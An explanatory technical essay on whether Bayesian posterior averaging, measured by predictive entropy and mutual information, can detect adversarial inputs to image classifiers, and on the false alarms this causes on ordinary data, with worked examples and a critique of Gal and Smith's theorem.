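# Bayesian Uncertainty as a Detector of Adversarial Inputs, and Its Cost on Ordinary Data

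## Adversarial inputs, posterior averaging and measures of uncertainty

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of classes. An adversarial input is one chosen to make the classifier give a wrong answer, usually with high confidence. Most classifiers in use are neural networks with a single setting of their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A Bayesian classifier averages the predictions of many parameter settings, all of which fit the training data. Where those settings disagree, the averaged prediction moves towards equal probabilities for the classes.

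Disagreement of this kind might reveal that somebody built an input to fool the classifier. The number of ordinary inputs that also become doubtful matters just as much, because a classifier that is unsure about everything would flag every attack and be useless. In *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, Bekasov and Murray (2018) found in a single experiment that careful averaging made their model uncertain on adversarial points, but also somewhat less confident on ordinary ones.

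### Three kinds of adversarial input

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They started from an image *x* that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change *r* that would make the network output some chosen wrong class *l*:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

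Here *f* is the classifier, *m* is the number of pixel values, and the last condition keeps every pixel within its legal range. Nobody can solve this exactly for a neural network, so they used a standard optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the size of *r* and the network's loss (the error that training reduces) on class *l*. This method worked on every network and sample they tried. AlexNet, an image network of the time, labelled a variety of photographs "ostrich" after an average distortion of about 0.0065, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. It had classified the original photographs correctly.

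Adversarial changes do far more harm than random noise. On MNIST, a standard set of small handwritten digit images, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise until a person could hardly read the digits, and about half the images were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes with roughly a sixteenth of the noise's spread reduced accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on an entirely separate set of images.

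Later work mostly turns the problem round: fix the size of the change, then make the error as large as possible. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, write it as

$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(\hat{y}(x+\eta),\, y)$$

which means that no pixel may move by more than ε, and that within this limit the attacker pushes up the loss on the correct label *y*. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step. It computes, for every pixel, which direction raises the loss, and moves that pixel by ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and pulls the image back inside the limit after each one.

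Both methods need the gradient of the loss, so in their basic form they need access to the model. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), calls an attacker with full knowledge of the system a white-box attacker, and one who can at most send queries and read the answers a black-box attacker. In an adaptive attack, the attacker also knows the defence and designs the attack to get past it.

Networks can also classify images that mean nothing to a person with near certainty. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) made such images by artificial evolution, repeatedly mutating a population of images and keeping those that got the highest confidence for some class. Against an MNIST network, fewer than 50 generations produced unrecognisable images that the network classified as each of the digits with 99.99% confidence. A network trained on ImageNet, a collection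 of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder to fool. When each pixel mutated independently, the median confidence was about 22% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes reached 99%. An encoding that favours regular, repeated patterns raised the median to 88% in 5,000 generations. Evolution still found new "fooling images" for the MNIST network after many rounds of adding earlier ones to the training set under a label of their own.

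*Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (Gal and Smith, 2018) defines an adversarial example as either an input far from the training data that gets a confident prediction, or a small change to a confidently classified input that produces a confident prediction of a different class.

Wrongly classified points that are valid inputs are difficult for any detector. Researchers usually describe them as lying on the data manifold, the comparatively thin set of valid inputs (images that really are digits, say) within the space of all possible pixel combinations. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built an artificial problem in which the manifold is known exactly, because each of the two classes is the surface of a sphere. Their network made no errors on 20 million random points,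 but an optimiser that could only move along the spheres still found points that the network misclassified.

With natural images it takes more care to say what counts. If an attacker redraws a handwritten 5 until it really is a 6, and the classifier answers "6", nothing has gone wrong. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, therefore require that the original label *y* remain the most probable one under the true distribution of the data:

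$$f(\tilde{x}) \neq y \quad \text{but} \quad p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \;\text{ for all } y' \neq y$$

An "8" with its tail shortened, which people still read as an 8 but the network does not, would be an on-manifold adversarial example. Stutz and colleagues argue that such errors are ordinary generalisation errors that are hard to find by chance. Standard perturbations, by contrast, seem to leave the manifold. On a synthetic set of letters where Stutz and colleagues could compute the manifold, the nearest valid image to a perturbed letter was almost always the original letter, so the attack had moved nearly straight off the manifold.

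In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) looked at the same divide on a controlled visual task with practically unlimited training data. Unrestricted attacks succeeded almost everywhere and often produced obvious mistakes. Confining the attacks to valid inputs cut adversarial errors by 90%. The remaining errors lay close to the true class boundary, where people also find the examples hard.

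Looking unlike anything in the training data is a plausible warning sign for perturbed and meaningless images, but a much weaker one for valid inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Those inputs can stand out only if the training data left their labels uncertain.

### Posterior averaging

Ordinary training searches for one parameter vector *w* that fits the data well. The Bayesian approach keeps every candidate and gives each one a weight. It begins with a prior, *p(w)*, a probability distribution that states which parameter values are plausible before any data come in. The likelihood, *p(D | w)*, is the probability that a network with parameters *w* gives to the labels in the training set *D*. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

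$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\, p(w)$$

Scaling the result so that it sums to one gives the posterior. A setting that gets many training labels wrong ends up with almost no weight. A large network has a great many settings that fit the training data equally well, and these keep the relative weights that the prior gave them.

To predict the label *y* of a new input *x*, one averages over the posterior:

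$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} p(y \mid x, w_i)$$

The integral has no closed form for neural networks. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) explain in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* that the practical substitute is the sum on the right, where $w_1, \dots, w_T$ are parameter settings drawn from the posterior. If three sampled networks give the class "7" probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.20, the averaged confidence is 0.71, although none of the networks gives a probability close to that.

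Training an ordinary network with the common penalty on large weights amounts to finding one peak of the posterior under a Gaussian prior, as Smith and Gal (2018) point out in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*. This discards the rest of the posterior, including any other models that fit the data equally well. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, note that the posterior narrows as data accumulate and that disagreement among the models vanishes in the limit. Keeping only one peak therefore loses little when data are plentiful but can lose a lot when they are scarce. The hope for detection is that the models that remain plausible under the posterior agree near the training data and diverge elsewhere, which depends on several further assumptions.

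Drawing the samples is the hard part, because the posterior over a modern neural network's weights has millions of dimensions and many separate peaks. Every practical method trades accuracy against computation.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the usual reference standard. It simulates a particle sliding over the surface of the posterior and records where the particle goes. If it runs long enough, its samples are exact, but it requires a lot of computation. Izmailov and colleagues ran it on 512 of Google's TPU chips and report that a single sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. Feng and colleagues put the practical limit at a few hundred thousand parameters.

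Other samplers include slice sampling, which Bekasov and Murray used on a small model, and stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds calibrated noise to ordinary training steps so that each step needs only a small batch of data. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) reports speed-ups of up to a factor of ten over approaches that use the No-U-Turn Sampler, a self-tuning form of HMC, but also reports that sampling remains much slower than non-Bayesian training even for small networks. According to *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026), current practice is to start the sampler from networks that are already trained and to pool several runs from different starting points.

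Variational inference fits a simple distribution, typically a Gaussian, as closely as possible to the posterior instead of drawing exact samples from it. In the most common version, each parameter has its own mean and variance, which doubles the number of values to learn.

The Laplace approximation also uses a Gaussian, but centers it on the peak that ordinary training found and sets its width from the curvature there. One can apply it after training, which is much of its appeal and the reason for software packages such as *laplax* (2025).

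Monte Carlo dropout takes even less computation. Dropout switches off random units of the network during training. The Monte Carlo version also does this at prediction time and treats each random pattern as one sampled model.

Ensembles average the predictions of several separately trained networks, without an explicit posterior. A bootstrap ensemble trains each member on its own randomly reweighted or resampled copy of the training data. A deep ensemble gives every member the same data and varies only the random starting parameters and the order in which the data arrive. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared these two sources of variation across several deep learning tasks and found that the randomness of training usually contributes more to the disagreement between members than resampling the data does. They give this as the reason deep ensembles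 work as well as they do.

Izmailov and colleagues found that the less computationally demanding of these methods give predictive distributions distinctly different from HMC's, though deep ensembles come closer than standard variational inference. We can therefore infer little about the exact posterior when Monte Carlo dropout misses an attack, or about a large network with dropout when HMC succeeds on a tiny model. The gap has been slow to close. In the doctoral thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, Miani (2026) proposes a less computationally demanding posterior for large models and writes that, at scale, Bayesian deep learning still "over-promises but under-delivers", mainly because learning a distribution takes more computation than learning a point.

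### Predictive entropy and mutual information

A detector needs to reduce the averaged prediction to a single number, and the choice of number matters because a classifier can be uncertain in two ways. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, which leaves several plausible models that disagree. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real ambiguity in the labels, and more data would not remove it, just as watching more tosses of a fair coin would not help anyone predict the next one.

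Gillis and Trappenberg caution that the split is a modelling convention, since the same variation can count as one or the other depending on the model class and the features the model receives. For example, a blurred photograph that is ambiguous on its own may not be ambiguous to a system that also receives the next frame of the video.

Write $\hat{p}_c$ for the averaged probability of class *c*. Predictive entropy is

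$$H[\hat{p}] = -\sum_c \hat{p}_c \ln \hat{p}_c$$

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. For two classes, it ranges from 0, when the average prediction is certain, to ln 2 ≈ 0.693, when the average is an even split. It combines both kinds of uncertainty because it depends only on the average, not on the individual predictions that produced it.

Mutual information subtracts the part that the individual models already account for. If $p_i$ is the prediction of the *i*-th sampled model,

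$$I = H[\hat{p}] - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} H[p_i]$$

This is the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty. Its name comes from another interpretation, as the amount one would expect to learn about the parameters from the true label of *x*.

An example with two models and two classes is enough to show the difference. The table gives each model's probability for the first class, and the other quantities are in nats.

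| Model A | Model B | Average | Predictive entropy | Mean entropy of A and B | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.509 | 0.102 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

In the top row, each model is nearly certain, but they predict different labels. Learning the true label would favor one model over the other at odds of 99 to 1, so the mutual information is close to its maximum. In the second row, both models give each label a probability of 0.50. The average prediction and the predictive entropy are the same as in the top row, but learning the label would give no evidence about which model is right. The 0.90 and 0.50 pair is a mixture of these two cases, because the models assign different levels of ambiguity to the input.

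The bottom row is the most worrying case, because both models are confidently wrong in the same way and both measures are low. Mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, because it is predictive entropy minus another entropy, which is never negative. In a two-class problem, once the averaged confidence in a class reaches 0.99, mutual information cannot exceed 0.056, whether or not that class is correct.

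Handwritten digits show why the difference matters for a detector. Some people's 1s look like 7s, and given such a digit, each model in a set of good models will split its probability between the two classes. Predictive entropy is then high, so a detector that relies on it wrongly flags the digit as adversarial. Mutual information stays low because the models all give similar predictions.

Smith and Gal tested this with blends of two MNIST digits. They made one set by mixing pixels directly, which produces two overlaid digits unlike anything in the training set. They made the other by mixing the compressed codes of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images into a few numbers and reconstruct them. These blends look like plausible if odd handwriting. Entropy rose in both sets wherever the class was unclear, while mutual information stayed roughly flat along the autoencoder blends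 and peaked on the pixel blends. They found the same pattern at the halfway point for 3,000 random pairs of digits. Their models used Monte Carlo dropout, so even a crude approximation of the posterior can separate ambiguity from unfamiliarity, at least on small, non-adversarial images.

A third score often used in the detection literature is softmax variance. The softmax is the final step of a network, which turns raw outputs into probabilities. Softmax variance is the variance of each class's probability across sampled models, averaged over the classes. Smith and Gal showed that it is, up to a constant factor, the first term in a series expansion of mutual information, and they suggest that this is why it had worked reasonably well.

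Their expansion is a rough one, and the result of Jain and Bates makes it sharper. Expanding the entropy around the averaged prediction gives

$$I \approx \sum_c \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_c)}{2\,\hat{p}_c}$$

so that each class's variance gets divided by twice its probability. When two models say 0.6 and 0.4, the variance of each class is 0.01 and the formula gives 0.0200, against a true value of 0.0201. For 0.99 and 0.01 it gives 0.480 instead of 0.637, so the approximation is good for mild disagreement and falls short for violent disagreement.

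Because of the division, the same variance in a two-class problem corresponds to about 25 times as much mutual information when the average probability is 0.99 as when it is 0.5. Plain softmax variance does not include this division, so it can rank inputs differently from mutual information when their averaged confidences are far apart.

### From a score to a detector

A detector flags an input when its uncertainty passes a threshold. What happens next depends on the design. Feng and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which the classifier answers below the threshold and declines to answer above it. A refusal is not a correct answer, and Bekasov and Murray stress that detecting adversarial inputs is not the same as fixing them.

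Any threshold can miss adversarial inputs and flag ordinary ones. The share of ordinary inputs flagged is the false-alarm rate. Suppose four ordinary inputs have mutual information of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.30, and three adversarial inputs have 0.04, 0.20 and 0.60. A threshold of 0.10 flags two of the three adversarial inputs and one of the four ordinary ones, so the false-alarm rate is 25%.

Lowering the threshold catches more adversarial inputs but also raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of adversarial inputs caught against the false-alarm rate, with one point for every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly picked adversarial input scores higher than a randomly picked ordinary one. In the example, the adversarial input scores higher in nine of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

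Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the classifier is typically *more* certain about adversarial inputs than about ordinary ones. Smith and Gal found this for predictive entropy on photographs of cats and dogs.

The AUC is convenient for comparing scores because it doesn't depend on any one threshold. For the same reason, it can hide how many ordinary inputs a detector flags at the threshold its operator has to choose. In the example, catching the attack that scores 0.04 requires a threshold below that value, which also flags half of the ordinary inputs.

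## Why uncertainty should rise on adversarial inputs, premise by premise

The argument for using posterior uncertainty to detect adversarial inputs has four steps:

1. Adversarial inputs lie where the training data leave the model undetermined.
2. Models that fit the training data equally well disagree there.
3. Disagreement lowers the confidence of the averaged prediction.
4. A threshold on the uncertainty therefore catches the adversarial inputs.

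Disagreement among plausible models lowers confidence almost as a matter of arithmetic. Most of the dispute is about where adversarial inputs lie and whether plausible models really disagree there.

### A classifier with two features

A model small enough to work out by hand shows the argument succeeding in one direction and failing in another. It gives class 1 the probability

$$p(y=1 \mid x, w) = \sigma(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

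The weighted sum inside the brackets is the logit. A logit of 0 means an even split, and a logit of 5 means a probability of 0.993. Suppose that in the training data feature 1 is close to +1 for class 1 and −1 for class 0, and that feature 2 is always zero. With many examples, the posterior for $w_1$ has a mean of about 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. In training, $w_2$ only multiplies zero, so its value doesn't affect the fit. Its posterior is therefore the same as its prior, here a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

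Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, prove the same thing for neural networks. If an input feature is zero throughout training, and the prior treats a first-layer weight on it as independent of the other weights, that weight's posterior is the same as its prior. MNIST has such features, because the corner pixels of its digit images are always black. When they sampled a network's weights with HMC, the weights on these "dead pixels" looked like random noise, whereas ordinary training with a penalty on large weights pushes them to nearly zero.

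Posterior averaging needs the mean of σ(*a*) when the logit *a* is Gaussian with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. This has no closed form, but MacKay (1992), in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, proposed a simple approximation. In the notation of Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, it amounts to

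$$p(y=1 \mid x, D) \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right)$$

At an ordinary input with feature 1 at 1 and feature 2 at 0, *m* is 5 and *s* is 0.1, so the averaged confidence in class 1 is 0.99. Raising feature 2 to 10 leaves the mean logit at 5, because $w_2$ averages to zero, but increases the logit's standard deviation to 10. The formula then divides 5 by about 6.35, and the confidence falls to 0.69. About 31% of the sampled models predict class 0, over half of them with a confidence above 0.99. Mutual information rises from almost zero to about 0.5 nats, which a sensible threshold would flag.

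Many of these models would individually misclassify the input after the same move. A model with $w_2 = -1$ has a logit of 5 − 10 = −5 and predicts class 0 with a confidence of 0.99. The averaged prediction is still correct but loses most of its confidence, as the argument implies.

Ten units is a large change, though, compared with feature 1's range of −1 to 1. Raising feature 2 to only 1 leaves the confidence at 0.986. In images, small changes to many pixels can have the same effect as a large change to one, because the variances add. Moving 100 dead pixels by one unit each is equivalent to moving one by 10. If the attacker may change each pixel by only 0.1, it takes 10,000 dead pixels, at least in this linear model.

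If feature 1 moves from 1 to −1 while feature 2 stays fixed, the mean logit becomes −5 and its standard deviation is still 0.1. Every sampled model switches to class 0 with a confidence of about 0.99, and mutual information stays near zero, so the detector does not flag the input. Halfway there, the prediction passes through an even split, but an attacker has no reason to stop there. When feature 1 is −3, well outside the range of the training data, the mean logit is −15 and the models' confidence is even higher, so an input can be far from the data and still have a prediction that the data determine.

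Whether the classifier is wrong about the flipped input depends on what determines the true label. If feature 1 alone determines it, an input at −1 belongs to class 0 and the classifier is right. The classifier is wrong if people label inputs by something else, such as the visible shape of an object, and feature 1 is a faint pattern that happened to accompany that shape in training. The feature's units are also arbitrary, so the change that flips the input could be small. If the pattern ran from −0.05 to 0.05 and the weight on it were 100, a change of 0.1 would flip every model's prediction.

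### Brittle patterns that predict the label

Smith and Gal hypothesize that adversarial images lie off the manifold of natural images, in regions where the model extrapolates without constraint. There is decent evidence that they lie off the manifold. On a set of synthetic digits whose density they could compute, Gal and Smith found that the density fell, on average, as a gradient attack altered an image, even while the image still resembled the original. In Stutz and colleagues' experiments, adversarial images of letters also left the manifold, almost at a right angle.

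The second half, that extrapolation there is unconstrained, is much less secure. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that attacks exploit patterns which really do predict the label. They treat a feature as any function *f* that turns an input into a number. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted change δ:

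$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second. Feature 1 in the logistic example is non-robust when its range is small. Ordinary training does not discourage the use of such features, because it rewards only how well they predict.

Their main experiment is a surprising one. They took training images and added a small adversarial change to each until an ordinary network assigned it to some other class. They then relabelled the image with that wrong class and trained a new network from scratch on the result. To a person, every label in this training set looks like a mistake. When Ilyas and colleagues had picked the wrong classes at random, the new network still classified 63.3% of the *unaltered* test images of CIFAR-10 correctly. (CIFAR-10 is a standard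 set of small photographs in ten classes, so guessing gives 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%.)

In a harder version, they relabelled all the images of a class as the same wrong class, so the visible content was consistently paired with the wrong label. The network still reached 43.7% accuracy. On a restricted version of ImageNet, it reached 87.9% in the easier version and 64.4% in the harder one. The network could have learned the right answers only from the adversarial changes to the images.

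If the evidence for a brittle pattern is in the training data, every model that fits the data well is likely to use it, and an attacker who alters the pattern shifts the predictions of all these models together. Ilyas and colleagues use this to explain why attacks on one network often fool others. They trained five other architectures on the relabelled images and found that attacks on the original network most often fooled the ones that had learned most from those images.

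Later work disputes how to describe these patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) asks whether they are generally useful, since a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone if they were as useful as natural image features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features are closely connected to robust ones and may be easier to interpret than adversarial changes suggest. Neither point helps a detector much, because a pattern can be useless for every other purpose and still have a well-determined weight in every model that learned from the same labels.

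Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that all adversarial inputs arise this way, and they cite a counterexample by Preetum Nakkiran. So the premise about location is true of only some attacks, depending partly on how large a change the attacker may make.

### Disagreement depends on the prior

Even if an adversarial input lies in a region with no training data, plausible models disagree there only if the prior included different possibilities for that region. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, illustrate this with a prior that allows just two functions, *g* and *h*, which differ everywhere. The data come from *g* over a limited range. Under exact inference, the posterior settles on *g* once there are enough data, and all epistemic uncertainty disappears inside and outside that range, so unfamiliar inputs trigger no warning.

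The hope that uncertainty grows with distance comes largely from Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its kernel, *k*, states how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together. A very wide Bayesian network becomes a Gaussian process under suitable priors, which is useful because regression with a Gaussian process has an exact posterior. Its variance at a new input $x_*$ has the form

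$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - \sum_i \beta_i(x_*)\, k(x_*, x_i)$$

where the $x_i$ are the training inputs and the coefficients $\beta_i$ depend on the data and on $x_*$. With the popular RBF kernel, which depends only on distance and decays quickly, the first term is constant and the sum is large only near training points. Uncertainty starts high everywhere and comes down only where there are data, which is just what a detector needs.

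Most networks in use correspond to other kernels. They are usually built with the ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. D'Angelo and Henning found that the kernel of a wide ReLU network has a prior variance that isn't constant and does not behave like a measure of distance. On a two-dimensional problem, the kernel's uncertainty did not follow the data. Networks of ordinary width showed the same pattern under HMC, so crude approximation is not the cause. Replacing the ReLU with a cosine restored the desired behaviour.

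Another experiment used pairs of MNIST digits, with exact inference for a wide ReLU network and 1,000 training images per pair. The model was much more uncertain about one ordinary test digit than about a picture of clothing from another dataset. These experiments show that Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee that uncertainty will work as a detector, but they treat classification as regression and most are in one or two dimensions, so they don't show that it fails on large image classifiers.

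The logistic example behaves the same way. Here is the averaged confidence in class 1 under two priors for $w_2$, with feature 1 held at 1. The model fits the training data equally well under both.

| Feature 2 | Prior standard deviation 1 | Prior standard deviation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 0.986 | 0.993 |
| 5 | 0.821 | 0.992 |
| 10 | 0.687 | 0.986 |
| 20 | 0.598 | 0.958 |

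With the narrower prior, a detector would let the input at 10 pass, and no quantity of similar training data would change that.

A wide prior is not obviously better, either. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues studied why Bayesian networks lose accuracy when test images come from a different source or are corrupted. On the most heavily pixelated version of CIFAR-10, a network sampled with HMC got 44% right, against 69% for the ordinarily trained one, although it was more than five percentage points better on clean images. They give the same explanation as in the example, that corruption activates inputs that were constant, or dependent on one another, in the training data, and the network multiplies these inputs by weights that are still random draws from the prior.

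As a remedy, Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior with low variance in those unused directions, which improves accuracy on shifted inputs. In the example, this means moving from the middle column of the table to the right-hand one. This change helps the classifier handle harmless corruption, but it also removes the disagreement that detection relies on.

D'Angelo and Henning suspect a general conflict between generalising well and being uncertain away from the data. In one of their experiments, on periodic data, a prior over periodic functions had a test error of 0.014, against 0.029 for the RBF prior, but it was also confident far beyond the data. Prior knowledge helps a model generalise by constraining its predictions where there are no examples, so the predictions of plausible models differ less there.

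The premise about disagreement often holds up quite well for inputs that nobody has chosen adversarially. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) tested whether mutual information from a Bayesian network trained on 5,000 MNIST digits could pick out images from four other datasets, including clothing and foreign scripts. The AUC was between 0.93 and 0.995, compared with 0.72 to 0.84 for the entropy of an ordinary network's prediction. The gap was wider with only 500 training digits, though part of it may reflect a better classifier, since the Bayesian network was also more accurate (93% against 84%).

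On CIFAR-10 the ranking reversed, and the ordinary network's entropy did better than mutual information. Entropy scored 0.96 on pictures of textures and 0.92 on pictures of places, while mutual information fell to 0.56 and 0.61. Raina and Schmah built the prior from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which may have left the sampled models too similar to make different predictions.

### How far the confidence falls

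An ordinary ReLU network becomes more confident without limit as one scales an input up. Kristiadi and colleagues cite a theorem to this effect and prove that a Gaussian distribution over the weights stops it. For a two-class network with the Gaussian on its last layer only, the confidence far from the data has a ceiling:

$$\lim_{\delta\to\infty} \text{confidence}(\delta x) \;\le\; \sigma\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{(\pi/8)\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right)$$

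Here μ is the mean of the weights, Σ is their covariance matrix, and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, which is the variance in the direction that the data determine best.

The ceiling is below one, but it can be so close to one that it guarantees very little. In the logistic example, the smallest variance is 0.01, for $w_1$, and the ceiling is only about 2 × 10⁻³⁵ below 1. The limit that confidence actually approaches depends on the direction in which the input is scaled up. It is 0.69 when the second feature is ten times the first, and 0.9996 when the two are equal. A later paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), treats a confidence of 1/*C* in each of *C* classes as the ideal far from the data, which the earlier theorem doesn't guarantee.

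One could push the confidence lower by widening the prior. Kristiadi and colleagues warn that this also makes the classifier underconfident on ordinary inputs.

They also prove that, in their approximation, averaging leaves the decision boundary unchanged, because dividing the mean logit by a positive number cannot change its sign. An input that flips the original network's label therefore flips the averaged label too, so any protection must come from reduced confidence.

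### Gal and Smith's theorem

Gal and Smith formalise the argument and prove that, under certain definitions, an idealised Bayesian network cannot have adversarial examples. They consider a two-class classifier whose output *p*, the averaged probability of class 1, varies continuously with the input. They call a prediction confident if *p* is above 1 − ε or below ε, and suggest ε = 0.1. They also assume that no training input has both labels.

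An idealised network outputs exactly 1 on every training point of class 1 and exactly 0 on every training point of class 0. The theorem's invariance condition extends this to every copy of a training point that a label-preserving change, such as a rotation, could produce. A Bayesian idealised network averages many idealised networks, so it also outputs the correct label exactly on all these points.

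By the lemma, each training point has a ball of positive radius around it in which the averaged prediction is confident and has the same label as the point. This is because the prediction is exactly 0 or 1 at the training point and is continuous, so it stays close to that value nearby.

An idealised *Bayesian* network must also have mutual information greater than *H*(ε), the entropy of a prediction of ε, everywhere outside the balls. For ε = 0.1, *H*(ε) is 0.325 nats.

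The theorem follows from two cases, since every input lies either outside all the balls or inside one. If an input lies outside all the balls, its mutual information exceeds *H*(ε), and so does its predictive entropy, which is at least as large. For two classes, this is possible only if *p* lies between ε and 1 − ε, so the prediction is not confident and the input does not count as adversarial. If an input lies inside a ball, its predicted label matches that of the training point at the centre, and Gal and Smith conclude that the prediction is correct.

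The theorem assumes high uncertainty outside the balls instead of deriving it from Bayes' rule or from any property of networks, and D'Angelo and Henning's examples show that exact inference does not guarantee it. Gal and Smith acknowledge that theirs is not an existence proof, that the definition can't hold for every architecture, and that even a Gaussian process's uncertainty may rise too slowly or not at all, depending on its kernel.

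No continuous two-class model can satisfy the definition as written. Inside the balls the prediction is confident, so by continuity *p* at their outer edge is still at least 1 − ε or at most ε. Both the entropy and the mutual information there are therefore at most *H*(ε). But the edge already counts as outside, where the definition requires more than *H*(ε). Requiring only that the averaged prediction not be confident outside the balls fixes this, but the assumption then contains most of the conclusion.

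To conclude that predictions inside the balls are correct, the proof must also assume that no ball crosses a true class boundary. The size of each ball depends on where the model stays confident, and the model can stay confident past the point where the true label changes. In the logistic example, where confidence at the training points is 0.993 and not exactly 1, the prediction around the point at 1 stays above 0.9 until feature 1 drops to 0.44. If the true label changes at 0.6, the model's predictions are confidently wrong for every input between 0.44 and 0.6, all of which are inside the ball.

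The theorem specifies exactly what properties a Bayesian network would need for detection to work. Experiments are needed to determine whether any real network comes close to having them.

### HMC on digits of known density

For this, Gal and Smith needed images whose probability they could calculate. They trained an autoencoder on MNIST that compresses each image into two numbers, kept the codes for the digits 0, 1 and 4, and placed a small Gaussian bump on each code. The bumps add up to a known density. They drew 5,000 codes from this density and decoded them into images to form the training set.

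With a small convolutional network and HMC, mutual information correlated strongly with density across a grid of decoded images. The sampled networks disagreed on the images that were improbable under the known distribution. This is about the best support the premise about disagreement has, because the inference was nearly exact and the density was known.

They then attacked the HMC network and an ordinary one with the momentum iterative method, a multi-step gradient attack that won a 2017 competition. As a control, they added plain noise of the same maximum size. The table shows the share of images whose label changed and the mean entropy of the predictions afterwards.

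| Largest change per pixel | Network | Labels changed by attack | Labels changed by noise | Entropy after attack | Entropy after noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | HMC | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | Ordinary | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | HMC | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | Ordinary | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

At the larger size, the attack changed nearly every label the ordinary network predicted, and the wrong predictions had almost full confidence. Against HMC, the attack was little more effective than noise, and the predictions became uncertain.

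Noise changed 10% and 23% of the HMC network's labels at the two sizes, but only 3% of the ordinary network's. Random weights on unused pixels, which Izmailov and colleagues describe, would produce this effect, though Gal and Smith did not test for it. At the larger size, the HMC network was nearly as uncertain about noisy images as about attacked ones, with entropies of 0.53 and 0.59. A detector based on entropy would therefore flag many images that are only noisy.

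The attack may also have been weaker than it looks. Gal and Smith drew a fresh sample from the posterior for each gradient computation to approximate an infinite ensemble. A single sample gives only a noisy estimate of the gradient for the ensemble's average. Momentum reduces some of that noise over the steps, but an attacker who averaged the gradients of many samples at each step would have a better estimate. The attack also did not try to keep the uncertainty low.

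So the result is good evidence that near-exact averaging resists an attack that easily fools a single network, but not that the method scales. The test images showed only three digits and were generated from a two-dimensional code. Monte Carlo dropout, a substitute for HMC that needs less computation, had gaps in its uncertainty even on MNIST.

### Errors that all the models share

Even with a perfect posterior, mutual information misses adversarial inputs on which the averaged prediction is confidently wrong, because it cannot exceed predictive entropy, which is low when confidence is high. In a two-class problem, the cap is 0.325 nats at an averaged confidence of 0.9, 0.199 at 0.95, and 0.008 at 0.999. Extra classes raise the cap only slightly. At a confidence of 0.99, it rises from 0.056 nats with two classes to 0.078 with ten.

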